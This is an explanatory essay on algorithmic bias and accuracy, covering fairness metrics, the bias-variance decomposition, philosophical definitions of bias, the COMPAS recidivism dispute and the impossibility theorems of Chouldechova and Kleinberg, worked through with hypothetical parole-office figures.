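# Bias and accuracy in AI systems, and whether they can be separated

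## How is the accuracy of a learned model measured?

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which its output matches the facts. People use "bias" more loosely, to mean that a system keeps erring in the same direction, that it treats one group of people worse than another, or sometimes that it repeats a pattern that is true but unwelcome. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes", which includes both injustice and plain error.

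The subject is older than today's AI. Birhane traces it through the 1990s, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by whether it came from society, from technical limits or from the way people used the system. The subject reached a wide public in 2016, when journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica reported that a score widely used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. Much of the argument since then has been about whether a developer can remove bias from a model without affecting its accuracy. A reader needs some vocabulary from statistics to follow that argument.

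### Fitting a model to records

A learned model is a rule that a computer works out from examples, rather than one a programmer writes. A parole office, for example, might want to predict which released prisoners the police will arrest again within two years. Its files on people released in the past each list features, such as age and number of earlier convictions, and a recorded outcome, called the label, which is 1 if the police made a new arrest and 0 if they did not. Fitting the model means searching for the rule whose predictions come closest to the labels on average.

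A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty based on the label, and the total penalty measures how close a model's predictions are to the labels. A common choice is squared loss, the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. If a model predicts a 0.8 chance that a person will be rearrested, that person adds 0.04 to the total if the label is 1 (rearrested) and 0.64 if it is 0 (not rearrested).

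Suppose that 100 people have identical features and that 80 of them have a rearrest on file. A rule that uses only the features has to give all 100 the same score, s, and its average loss on them is 0.8(1 − s)² + 0.2s². A score of 1 gives a loss of 0.20, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25. The minimum is 0.16, at s = 0.8. Minimising squared loss therefore moves the score towards the frequency of the label among people with the same recorded features. In real data, people seldom have identical features, because the number of possible combinations is enormous. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the usual solution, in which the learning algorithm picks a rule with a low loss from a limited family.

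The office turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging everyone above it. If a wrong flag is as bad as a missed rearrest, the best threshold is a 50% chance of rearrest, which gives the fewest errors. If a wrong flag is nine times as bad, the best threshold is 90%.

The office cannot measure the model's accuracy on the files it fitted the model to, because the score would be too high. The standard remedy is to keep some files out of the fitting and compute the average loss, or the share of correct predictions, on those. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*, the held-out data must be new in the same way as the cases the model will be used on. In their example, 600 short brain recordings from 30 patients are still only 30 independent cases if the aim is to predict for new patients. The parole office has the same problem with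 a man who has been in and out of prison five times. If three of his files go into the fitting and two into the test, the test partly measures how well the model has fitted him in particular.

Even a clean test only estimates a model's accuracy. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, distinguish the true risk, which is the average loss over the whole population, from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the available files. Nobody can compute the true risk. Also, however the files are split, the held-back ones come from the same source as the rest, so the test measures agreement with recorded outcomes, which can be wrong.

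### Two groups of a thousand

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 released prisoners. According to the files, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B were rearrested. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, so the base rate of rearrest is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

Suppose the office's model gives each person a score of either 80% or 5%, and the office flags everyone who scores 80%. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the office flagged them and whether the files show a rearrest. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out real defendants' risk scores the same way.

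| | A, flagged | A, not flagged | B, flagged | B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest on file | 480 | 20 | 160 | 40 |
| No rearrest on file | 120 | 380 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 200 | 800 |

By convention, a flag is called a "positive", even when it is bad for the person flagged. The 120 people in A who were flagged but not rearrested are false positives, and the 20 who were rearrested but not flagged are false negatives. All the usual measures are ratios of these cells.

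| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Correct predictions as a share of everyone | 86% | 92% |
| False positive rate | Flagged people as a share of those with no rearrest | 24% | 5% |
| False negative rate | Unflagged people as a share of those with a rearrest | 4% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | People with a rearrest as a share of those flagged | 80% | 80% |

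Overall accuracy, the most familiar of these figures, is 89% across both groups. A model can score well on this measure without being useful. One that never flags anybody is right about the 80% of group B who have no rearrest, but it identifies none of the rest. Overall accuracy can also stay high when a model does badly on a small group. If B had 50 members and the model were wrong about all of them, overall accuracy would still be about 82%.

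The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to mix up because both involve the people whom the model flagged wrongly, but they have different denominators. In group A there are 120 such people. They make up 24% of the 500 people who have no rearrest on file, so the false positive rate is 24%. They also make up 20% of the 600 people who were flagged, so the positive predictive value is 80%. Someone who has stayed out of trouble will care about the false positive rate, since it gives the chance that a person like them is flagged anyway. A parole officer looking at a flagged file will want the positive predictive value.

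### Comparing the groups

Fairness criteria take one or more of these quantities and require them to be equal across groups. Three come up constantly.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups roughly as the requirement that, in each group, about a fraction z of the people given a probability z of having the outcome do have it. The parole model meets this requirement. Of those who score 80%, 480 out of 600 in A and 160 out of 200 in B have a rearrest on file, which is 80% in both groups. Of those who score 5%, 20 out of 400 in A and 40 out of 800 in B do, which is 5% in both. An officer can therefore read a score without asking which group the person belongs to.

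Models are often close to calibrated even without deliberate calibration, because minimising the loss already moves scores towards observed frequencies. *Classification* describes a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fitted to predict income from American census survey records in California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women.

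A calibrated score is not necessarily informative. A model that gave everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated within groups, but the officer could not use it to distinguish between people in the same group. Its average squared loss would be 0.205, compared with 0.0925 for the model in the table.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. This model flags 60% of A and 20% of B, so it fails. The definition doesn't use recorded outcomes, so one can check it without knowing whether any prediction was right.

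Equalised odds does use the outcomes. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it as the requirement that, among people with the same outcome, the prediction be statistically independent of group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means the groups must have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The parole model fails both requirements, with false positive rates of 24% and 5% for the two groups and false negative rates of 4% and 20%.

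A model that predicted every recorded rearrest perfectly would flag 500 people in A and 200 in B. It would satisfy equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues stress, because both its error rates would be zero in both groups, but it would violate statistical parity. A model that flagged all 2,000 people would satisfy both criteria, with an overall accuracy of 35%. Between these extremes, the two criteria can conflict with each other and with calibration.

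### Statistical bias, variance and noise

Statisticians use the word "bias" more narrowly. The statistical bias of an estimation method is the difference between its average estimate, over all the samples it might have been given, and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Because bias in this sense is a property of the method, it cannot be seen in a single model fitted to a single dataset.

Statistical bias is one of three parts of expected squared error. Write f for the true chance of rearrest for a certain kind of person, f̂ for the model's prediction, which depends on the files that happened to be available, and Y for what a new person of that kind goes on to do. Then

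E[(Y − f̂)²] = Var(Y) + (E[f̂] − f)² + Var(f̂)

or in words, noise plus squared bias plus variance. To see why, split the error into three pieces: the distance from the new person's outcome to the true chance, from the true chance to the method's average prediction, and from that average to the prediction this particular sample produced. Squaring the sum gives the three squares and some cross terms. The cross terms average out to zero, because the first and last pieces each have an average of zero and the new person's luck is independent of the old files.

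Suppose everyone in group B has a true chance of rearrest of 20%, and an office that does not know this has only ten files from B. One method reports the share of rearrests among the ten. This averages 20%, so it has no statistical bias, but any given ten files might include no rearrests or four. Its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. A second method reports the midpoint between that share and 35%, the rearrest rate of A and B together. Its average answer is 27.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too high, but it varies only half as much from sample to sample, so its variance is a quarter as large. The noise is 0.16 with either method, since nobody can predict a one-in-five event for an individual any better than that.

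| Method | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in 10 files | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0160 | 0.1760 |
| Halfway to 35%, 10 files | 0.1600 | 0.0056 | 0.0040 | 0.1696 |
| Share in 100 files | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.1616 |
| Halfway to 35%, 100 files | 0.1600 | 0.0056 | 0.0004 | 0.1660 |

The biased method has a lower total error with ten files but a higher one with a hundred, and the changeover comes at 22 files. More data reduces the variance but not this bias, which counts as systematic error because it is in the same direction every time and averaging does not remove it. A model too simple for its subject has the same problem. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve will still be inaccurate even with infinite data.

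Practitioners routinely accept some bias to reduce variance. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model, adds a penalty on large coefficients to the loss, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Bandeira and colleagues show how the added bias can increase the expected error by less than the drop in variance reduces it. They also recount a result of the statistician Charles Stein that surprised people at the time. For anyone estimating three or more quantities at once, some biased method that pulls the estimates towards a common point has a lower expected squared error than the standard unbiased method, whatever the true values are.

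None of this involves social bias, which is a difference people find objectionable in how a model treats or represents groups. The halfway method leans upwards for group B and, if the true chance for group A is 50%, downwards for group A. With ten files from each group, it reduces the expected error for both. Somebody might still object to the lean, but the formula has no term for that objection. Baygin and colleagues note that the formula's three-part sum holds for squared loss, and that yes-or-no classification has similar ideas but no single identity of this form.

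### Language models

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, fits this scheme only partly. Its first stage of training has labels and a loss. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is large when the word that actually follows had a low probability. That word is the label, whether or not the text is true. In the second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model to make its answers more useful, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as a growing source of recent improvements. The finished model can draft a letter, explain a court ruling or take a position on a tax, and no set of labels gives the one right output for each request. Researchers therefore cannot build a single four-cell table for the whole model, though they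 can build one for a narrow task, such as marking statements true or false, once they have settled what counts as true.

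## Is every bias a departure from the truth?

Statistical bias is by definition a kind of error, but social bias is not. People sometimes call a system socially biased even when it seems to get nothing wrong, such as a loan model that correctly predicts who will repay. Several philosophers have looked for a single definition that covers all uses of the word "bias", but they disagree about whether a biased system has to be mistaken about anything.

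### Error, standards and symmetry

On the error account, a system is biased when its output deviates systematically from the true value. Many scientists use the word this way. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, quote a remark that researchers trained in psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, treat bias as "practically synonymous with error". They also quote a review that defines bias as systematic error with unfair results, which adds a moral condition but still requires an error. If the error account is right, bias and accuracy can hardly be separated, because removing a bias removes an error (though variance may rise as a result, as it does with small samples).

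Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias more broadly, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Women make up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. In Danks and London's terms, both professions are statistically biased relative to the population, because both figures are far from women's share of it. Whether either profession is morally biased depends on the right moral standard and on how the numbers came about.

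Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, keep this norm-relative account but require the deviation to be systematic. They also count deviations in a model's performance and impact, so a model can be biased in its effects even if its predictions are right. Their running example is a model that predicts which students will succeed, and they note that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

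Sometimes no model can meet every standard. Suppose the law forbids decision-makers from using a characteristic that helps predict the outcome. Danks and London call this a forced choice, since a model is legally biased if it uses the characteristic and statistically biased if it ignores it. Asking for an "unbiased" model without naming a standard makes no sense here.

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly starts from a similar idea, that bias is a systematic departure from a norm, but he requires the norm to be genuine. Calling someone biased in this sense is always a criticism, and people who disagree about which norms are genuine will disagree about who is biased.

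But definitions built on standards are too broad. Waters and Honenberger object that every crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and that an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from the team's standard, yet nobody would call the crime or the performance biased. Requiring the deviation to be systematic excludes the athlete's one bad day, but still counts a habitual burglar as biased. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, gives the counterexample of a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle".

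Kelly observes that the norms in typical cases of bias demand some kind of symmetry. A referee should apply the same rules to both teams, and a fair coin lands heads as often as tails. Waters and Honenberger use this observation to define bias in AI as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They argue that many asymmetries in an AI system are harmless or even necessary, since a perfectly symmetrical model would misdescribe an uneven world. An asymmetry becomes objectionable if it makes the system represent something inaccurately, leads to unfair treatment, or departs from a sound process, such as the rules of probability. More than one can apply at once. If a company trains a model of consumer preferences on an unrepresentative sample of women, the model will be less accurate about women, which is also unfair to them.

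Johnson's survey compares Kelly's view with a functional account, defended by Johnson and Louise Antony, which starts from the fact that evidence usually fits more than one conclusion. A shaded circle printed on a flat page can look like a bump, because the human visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption is a bias in the functional sense because it lets the viewer settle on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence. It is usually right, because sunlight comes from above, but it is wrong about the printed circle. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the same point about machine learning in 1980, arguing that a program cannot predict anything new without some basis for choosing among the rules that fit its examples equally well.

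The functional account applies to both people and machines. Johnson imagines that Mary applies to study mathematics and is rejected in three different ways. A traditionalist rejects her because he believes women are worse at abstract thought. An evaluator who sincerely professes equality rejects her because she just seems less suitable. A program called MatGPT, trained on the careers of past students, most of them men, also rejects her. In each case "woman" leads to "unsuitable", although only the traditionalist holds that belief about women.

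On this account, bias isn't always an error. But the account also implies that every learned model is biased, including the best ones, so calling a model biased doesn't help a developer decide what to fix. Johnson accepts that we need a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones.

### The same four cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases, which should include accurate and inaccurate systems, each with and without an apparent social bias.

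Danks and London describe a self-driving car whose makers train it only in Pittsburgh but intend it for use across the United States. The car would learn local driving customs and misjudge traffic elsewhere. On the error account, it is biased because its errors are systematic, even if no social group fares worse. It is also biased on the norm-relative account if the standard is American driving, but Danks and London note that it may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh's traffic. On the symmetry account, the data favour one city over the others, which is objectionable because it makes the car inaccurate.

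In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson imagines a program that uses a person's age to predict whether they are good with computers. It finds the people closest in age in its training data and predicts the label that most of them have. Suppose whoever labelled the data was prejudiced and marked old people as bad with computers when they were not. The program will then underrate old people. This is bias under all the definitions, but for different reasons. On the error account, it is the same kind of fault as the car's. On the other two accounts, the program also wrongs somebody, because it violates a moral standard on one and treats people unfairly on the other.

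A hospital's records will show more prostate cancer among male patients than among female ones. Waters and Honenberger count this as a bias because it is an asymmetry between groups, but they add that no one needs to do anything about it. Under the error account, the records are not biased, because they are correct. Under the norm-relative account, the answer depends on the norm. The figures deviate from a standard of equal rates, as the aerospace figures do, but not from the true rates or from any moral norm that people hold.

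*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) presents the hardest case. A bank's algorithm is less likely to grant loans to members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because they face discrimination in education, housing and work, so they really are less likely to repay. On the error account, the algorithm is not biased. It is not biased by a statistical standard either, though it may be by a moral one. On the symmetry account, it is certainly biased, and since its predictions are accurate, the main remaining question is whether it is unfair.

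| Case | Error account | Norm-relative account | Symmetry account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained only in Pittsburgh | Biased | Biased by the standard of American driving | Biased, and objectionable as inaccurate |
| Program trained on prejudiced labels | Biased | Biased by statistical and moral standards | Biased, and objectionable as inaccurate and unfair |
| Prostate cancer records | Not biased | Biased only by a standard of equal rates | Biased, but harmless |
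| Accurate loan algorithm | Not biased | Depends on the moral standard | Biased, and objectionable if unfair |

Johnson's age program would move from the second row to the fourth if old people really were worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them. A careful sample with accurate labels would then produce much the same program. Johnson still calls such a trend problematic, and suspects that patterns of this kind lie behind many real cases of algorithmic bias. People disagree about whether a correct prediction can be wrongly biased, and their definitions of bias already reflect that disagreement.

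Some of what people call bias involves no claim that could be true or false. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started last. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks. An alphabetical list makes no prediction, so there is no true value to compare it with. Stinson also supervised an exam in a hall set aside for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The same rule harmed nobody there, because these students had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

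A defender of the error account can reply that what happened in Toronto was unfair but was not bias. That might be a real disagreement or only a choice of words.

### Which disagreements are about the word

One way to find out is to drop the word "bias" and see what the two sides still disagree about. Everyone accepts the rates in the prostate cancer records and agrees that they need no correction, so no disagreement remains there. The same is true of coins. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against Kelly's idea that "bias" has a second sense that implies no criticism, in which a coin can be biased. Philosophers have reasons to care whether Kelly is right, but the answer would not change how anyone expects the coin to land.

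The remaining questions about the car and the prejudiced labels are mostly practical or factual, such as where the car is meant to drive and how good old people actually are with computers. The loan algorithm, however, raises a question of justice. Two people can agree on every repayment rate and still disagree about whether the bank should lend on those terms and who should bear the burden of past discrimination. More data on repayment will not settle that disagreement.

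Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, want writers to specify which kind of bias they mean, whom it affects and where in the system it arises. But they reject Danks and London's neutral definition of the word. When members of the public call for an end to algorithmic bias, Edenberg and Wood argue, they usually mean an end to racism, sexism and similar prejudices. If experts define bias as any deviation from any standard, nobody can eliminate it, and opponents of change can dismiss the public's demand as "calling for round squares". A company could also announce that its model has no statistical bias, as though that answered a complaint about injustice.

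A critic can also cause the opposite confusion by showing that a model gives two groups different average scores and calling the difference a bias. Readers may then conclude that the scores are wrong, which would be false in the loan case. Both sides can avoid the confusion by adding an adjective to specify which sense of "bias" they mean.

### Does the charge impose a morality on others?

Muralidharan and colleagues raise a different worry about moral definitions of bias. Calling an algorithm biased, in a regulation or a protest, means demanding that somebody fix it, stop using it or compensate its victims. They argue that people who exercise power over others may make a moral demand only if no one could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise they are imposing their will. A disagreement counts as reasonable only if it persists when both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good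 evidence and have adequate moral motives.

Muralidharan and colleagues then argue that the usual definitions of algorithmic bias fail this test because they take two contested claims for granted. The first is egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Other theories of justice give priority to the worst off, require only that everyone have enough, or rule out only force and fraud. The second is that anything that contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong. They give the example of Taylor Swift, whose ticket sales arguably widen inequalities that she benefits from unjustly. It is hard to believe that she does wrong by selling tickets.

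Muralidharan and colleagues' main example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Trained graders detect 90% of the screened patients who need to see a specialist. A hypothetical algorithm detects 97% of such patients in ethnic group M and 100% of the rest. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has widened. A strict egalitarian would object to this, while someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone have enough would probably not. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that nobody should use their power to call this algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% of cases in group M, care would fall below the standard that doctors already meet, and they argue that its unrestricted use would then be wrong under every reasonable theory. By this reasoning, the verdict depends on the existing standard of care rather than the size of the gap, so a rate of 91% would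 probably be acceptable.

Their proposed definition of bias has three conditions. The algorithm must be less accurate for one group than for others, its use must be unjust by even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and it must be beyond reasonable dispute that the injustice comes from users shirking their responsibilities. Lower accuracy for a group is therefore necessary for bias but not sufficient. If the bank's algorithm is as accurate for the minority as for everyone else, it is not biased by this definition, however unjust its effects.

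One reply is that the argument is mainly about when powerful people may make an accusation, and an accusation can be true even when it would be wrong to enforce it. Muralidharan and colleagues exempt, for example, philosophy seminars and company heads deciding about their own products. If a company head may conclude on egalitarian grounds that the company's algorithm is biased, then "bias" still has an intelligible egalitarian meaning, and the conclusion may be correct.

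The standard of proof is also open to question. Under this standard, the least demanding theory prevails when reasonable people disagree, and Muralidharan and colleagues concede that many readers will find this implausible. Two years earlier, Edenberg and Wood drew a less strict test from the political philosopher John Rawls. Citizens will never agree on every policy, but a policy can be legitimate if its supporters justify it by appealing to shared values such as freedom, equality and fairness. Rawls also held that a theory of justice needs revising if it cannot explain certain firm convictions, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust.

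A bank that refuses a loan also exercises power. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, uses the same tradition to ask how decision-makers should justify an automated system's outputs to the people affected. On this view, the bank owes the rejected applicant a justification, just as the critic owes one to the bank. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, doubts that this is enough and would first examine the unstated moral assumptions of the society where people build and use the algorithm.

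The objection is strongest against a regulator who writes a contested theory of equality into a definition and presents it as a technical term. It is weaker as an account of what bias is, but it helps explain why many people would prefer the error account, which seems to require no theory of justice.

### An agreed target and its true value

The error account is attractive because it lets measurement settle a charge of bias. This works only if people agree on what the model is supposed to predict and someone can find out the true value.

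Fazelpour and Danks's example of a university shows how hard it can be to agree on a target. "Student success" could mean grades, salary after graduation, the prestige of an employer or the respect of fellow students. Even "grades" is ambiguous, because minority students may face extra difficulties in their first year. Suppose students from one group average 2.6 out of 4 in the first year and 3.0 in the second, while everyone else averages 3.0 in both. A model that predicts 2.6 for the group has no systematic error if the target is first-year grades, but its prediction is 0.4 too low if the target is second-year grades. Even on the error account, then, the university cannot say whether its model is biased until it decides which outcome it cares about, and its members want different things. Danks and London suggest that developers of a model for allocating healthcare might even deliberately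 train it on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the present one. The model would then be wrong about the world as it is, but its developers would not consider that a fault.

After developers choose a target, they have to measure it. The university has no grades for the applicants it rejected. If it measures success partly by asking staff for their opinions, a model can match those opinions perfectly and reproduce any prejudice in them. Developers often call the recorded outcome the "ground truth", but Fazelpour and Danks point out that it is often only a biased proxy for what developers want to know. The loan example avoids this problem because its inventors stipulate that the algorithm is accurate. A real bank sees repayments only from the people it lends to, so its records can't show whether it was right about the people it turned away.

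## Why do fairness measures conflict, and which of them detects bias?

People who agree on what a model should predict and accept the records of what happened can still disagree about whether it is biased, because there are several ways to count its errors. The best-known case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that American courts used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, based the score on 137 questions, none of them about race, that covered matters such as earlier arrests, work, housing and friends' criminal records.

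### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with public criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as a flag, because Northpointe's guide said medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. They counted a defendant as reoffending if the records showed a new arrest within two years. The results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants were as follows.

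| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |

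ProPublica based its charge of bias on two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black people higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white people lower risk far more often than Black people.

Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, since 63% and 59% are close. The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp added that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica had published the 63% and 59% itself, so the main dispute was over which figures mattered. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes one measure as the outcomes of people with a given score, and the other as the scores that people with a given outcome had received.

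Raising ProPublica's threshold to count only scores above 7, as some critics thought it should, would not have helped Northpointe much, because Chouldechova found that error rates differed by race at every threshold. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to wrongly receive a high score.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious problem. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%, so the base rates and positive predictive values in the table are too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. Each of these rates is a share of people with the same outcome, and adding more reoffenders of the same kind doesn't change that share.

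### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's complaint are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The model flags all of these except the share it misses, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. At a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

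FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the parole office adopts a new model that has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. In group A, 500 people have a rearrest on file, and the model flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 375 people, 75 of them wrongly. That is 15% of the 500 people in A with no rearrest. In group B, the model flags 120 of the 200 people with a rearrest. It flags 150 people in total, so 30 are flagged wrongly, or 3.75% of the 800 people in B with no rearrest.

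Someone who is not rearrested is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. This difference comes entirely from the first term of the formula, the odds of rearrest, which are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B.

The office can close this gap only by creating another. It could lower A's false positive rate to 3.75% and keep the PPV at 80%, but it would then miss 85% of A's reoffenders. Or it could raise B's false positive rate to 15% while still finding 60% of B's reoffenders. It would then flag 120 people in B wrongly and 120 correctly, so flags would be correct 80% of the time in A but only half the time in B.

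The formula also explains much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. In ProPublica's data, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. Even if the PPV and the false negative rate had been the same for both races, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

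The four cells must satisfy the formula even if every outcome is recorded correctly. Whether arrests are a fair record of offences is a serious but separate question. Correcting the records would remove the conflict only if the true base rates were equal.

The conflict still has consequences for people. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every flagged person the same extra penalty. If the parole office keeps every flagged person in prison for another 12 months, people in A who would not have been rearrested serve an extra 1.8 months on average, compared with less than half a month for their counterparts in B.

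Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem about scores, which needs no threshold. They showed that a scoring method can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not have it. The second and third correspond to equal false negative and false positive rates.

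The proof is short enough to follow with the parole office's figures. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people with no rearrest and y the average score of people with one, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. Then

500x + 500y = 500 (group A)

800x + 200y = 200 (group B)

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting that into the second gives 600x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who will be rearrested then has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction. The office's original model, with its scores of 80% and 5%, is calibrated but imperfect, so its averages have to differ between the groups. People who are rearrested average 77% in A and 65% in B, and people who are not average 23% in A and about 9% in B.

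When base rates are equal, the two equations become identical, and imperfect scores can satisfy them, for example by giving everyone the base rate as their score. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software, because it does not depend on how anyone arrived at the scores.

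### People, rooms and coins

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores is open to some natural complaint of bias. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these complaints, though natural, are mistaken. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he collects eleven criteria from the literature and tests them on a clearly fair system.

Every person in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then enters one of two rooms at random. To predict whose coins will land heads, an algorithm uses the number on each label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do better.

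In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 75% and 8 have coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. Suppose the coins land in exactly these proportions, so that 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31.25% | 48% |
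| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value (share of "tails" predictions that are right) | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

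The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria. It cannot violate the eleventh, calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 60% has a 60% chance of heads in either room. Since the algorithm is fair to people in both rooms, Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten. The impossibility theorems are then less alarming than they look, because they show only that a model cannot combine calibration with criteria that fairness doesn't require.

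The base rates in the two rooms are equal, so they cannot explain the differences, which come from how risk is distributed. Most of the coins in room A are far from 50%, which makes them easy to predict, while all of those in room B are close to it. Any method that applies one threshold to both rooms will make more mistakes in B. Economists and legal scholars call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone on one side of a threshold, including people nowhere near it, whereas a difference in treatment would show up in how the system handles borderline cases.

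Error rates can change even when nobody is treated differently. In the parole office's original table, group A's false positive rate is 24% (120 of the 500 people who were not rearrested). Suppose the courts start imprisoning people in A for minor offences, and 1,000 of these people, each with a 5% risk of rearrest, are later added to the files. The model flags none of them, and 950 are not rearrested. The false positive rate falls to 120 out of 1,450, or about 8%, although the same 120 people are still wrongly flagged. An auditor who looked only at that rate would report an improvement.

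One objection to the coin case is that its predictions aren't unfair because they do no harm. Hedden replies that attaching prizes and penalties to them need not make them unfair to either room. A stronger objection, which Hedden grants, is that rooms are nothing like races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B for generations, and being in room B does not affect which coin a person holds. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) presents a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, which states in its subtitle that morally distinct types of prediction "necessitate different fairness constraints". Hedden's defence is that one case of a fair algorithm violating a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary. That is logically correct, but the coin case cannot refute the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary when the groups have a history like that of Black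 and white Americans, because the groups in the two rooms have no such history.

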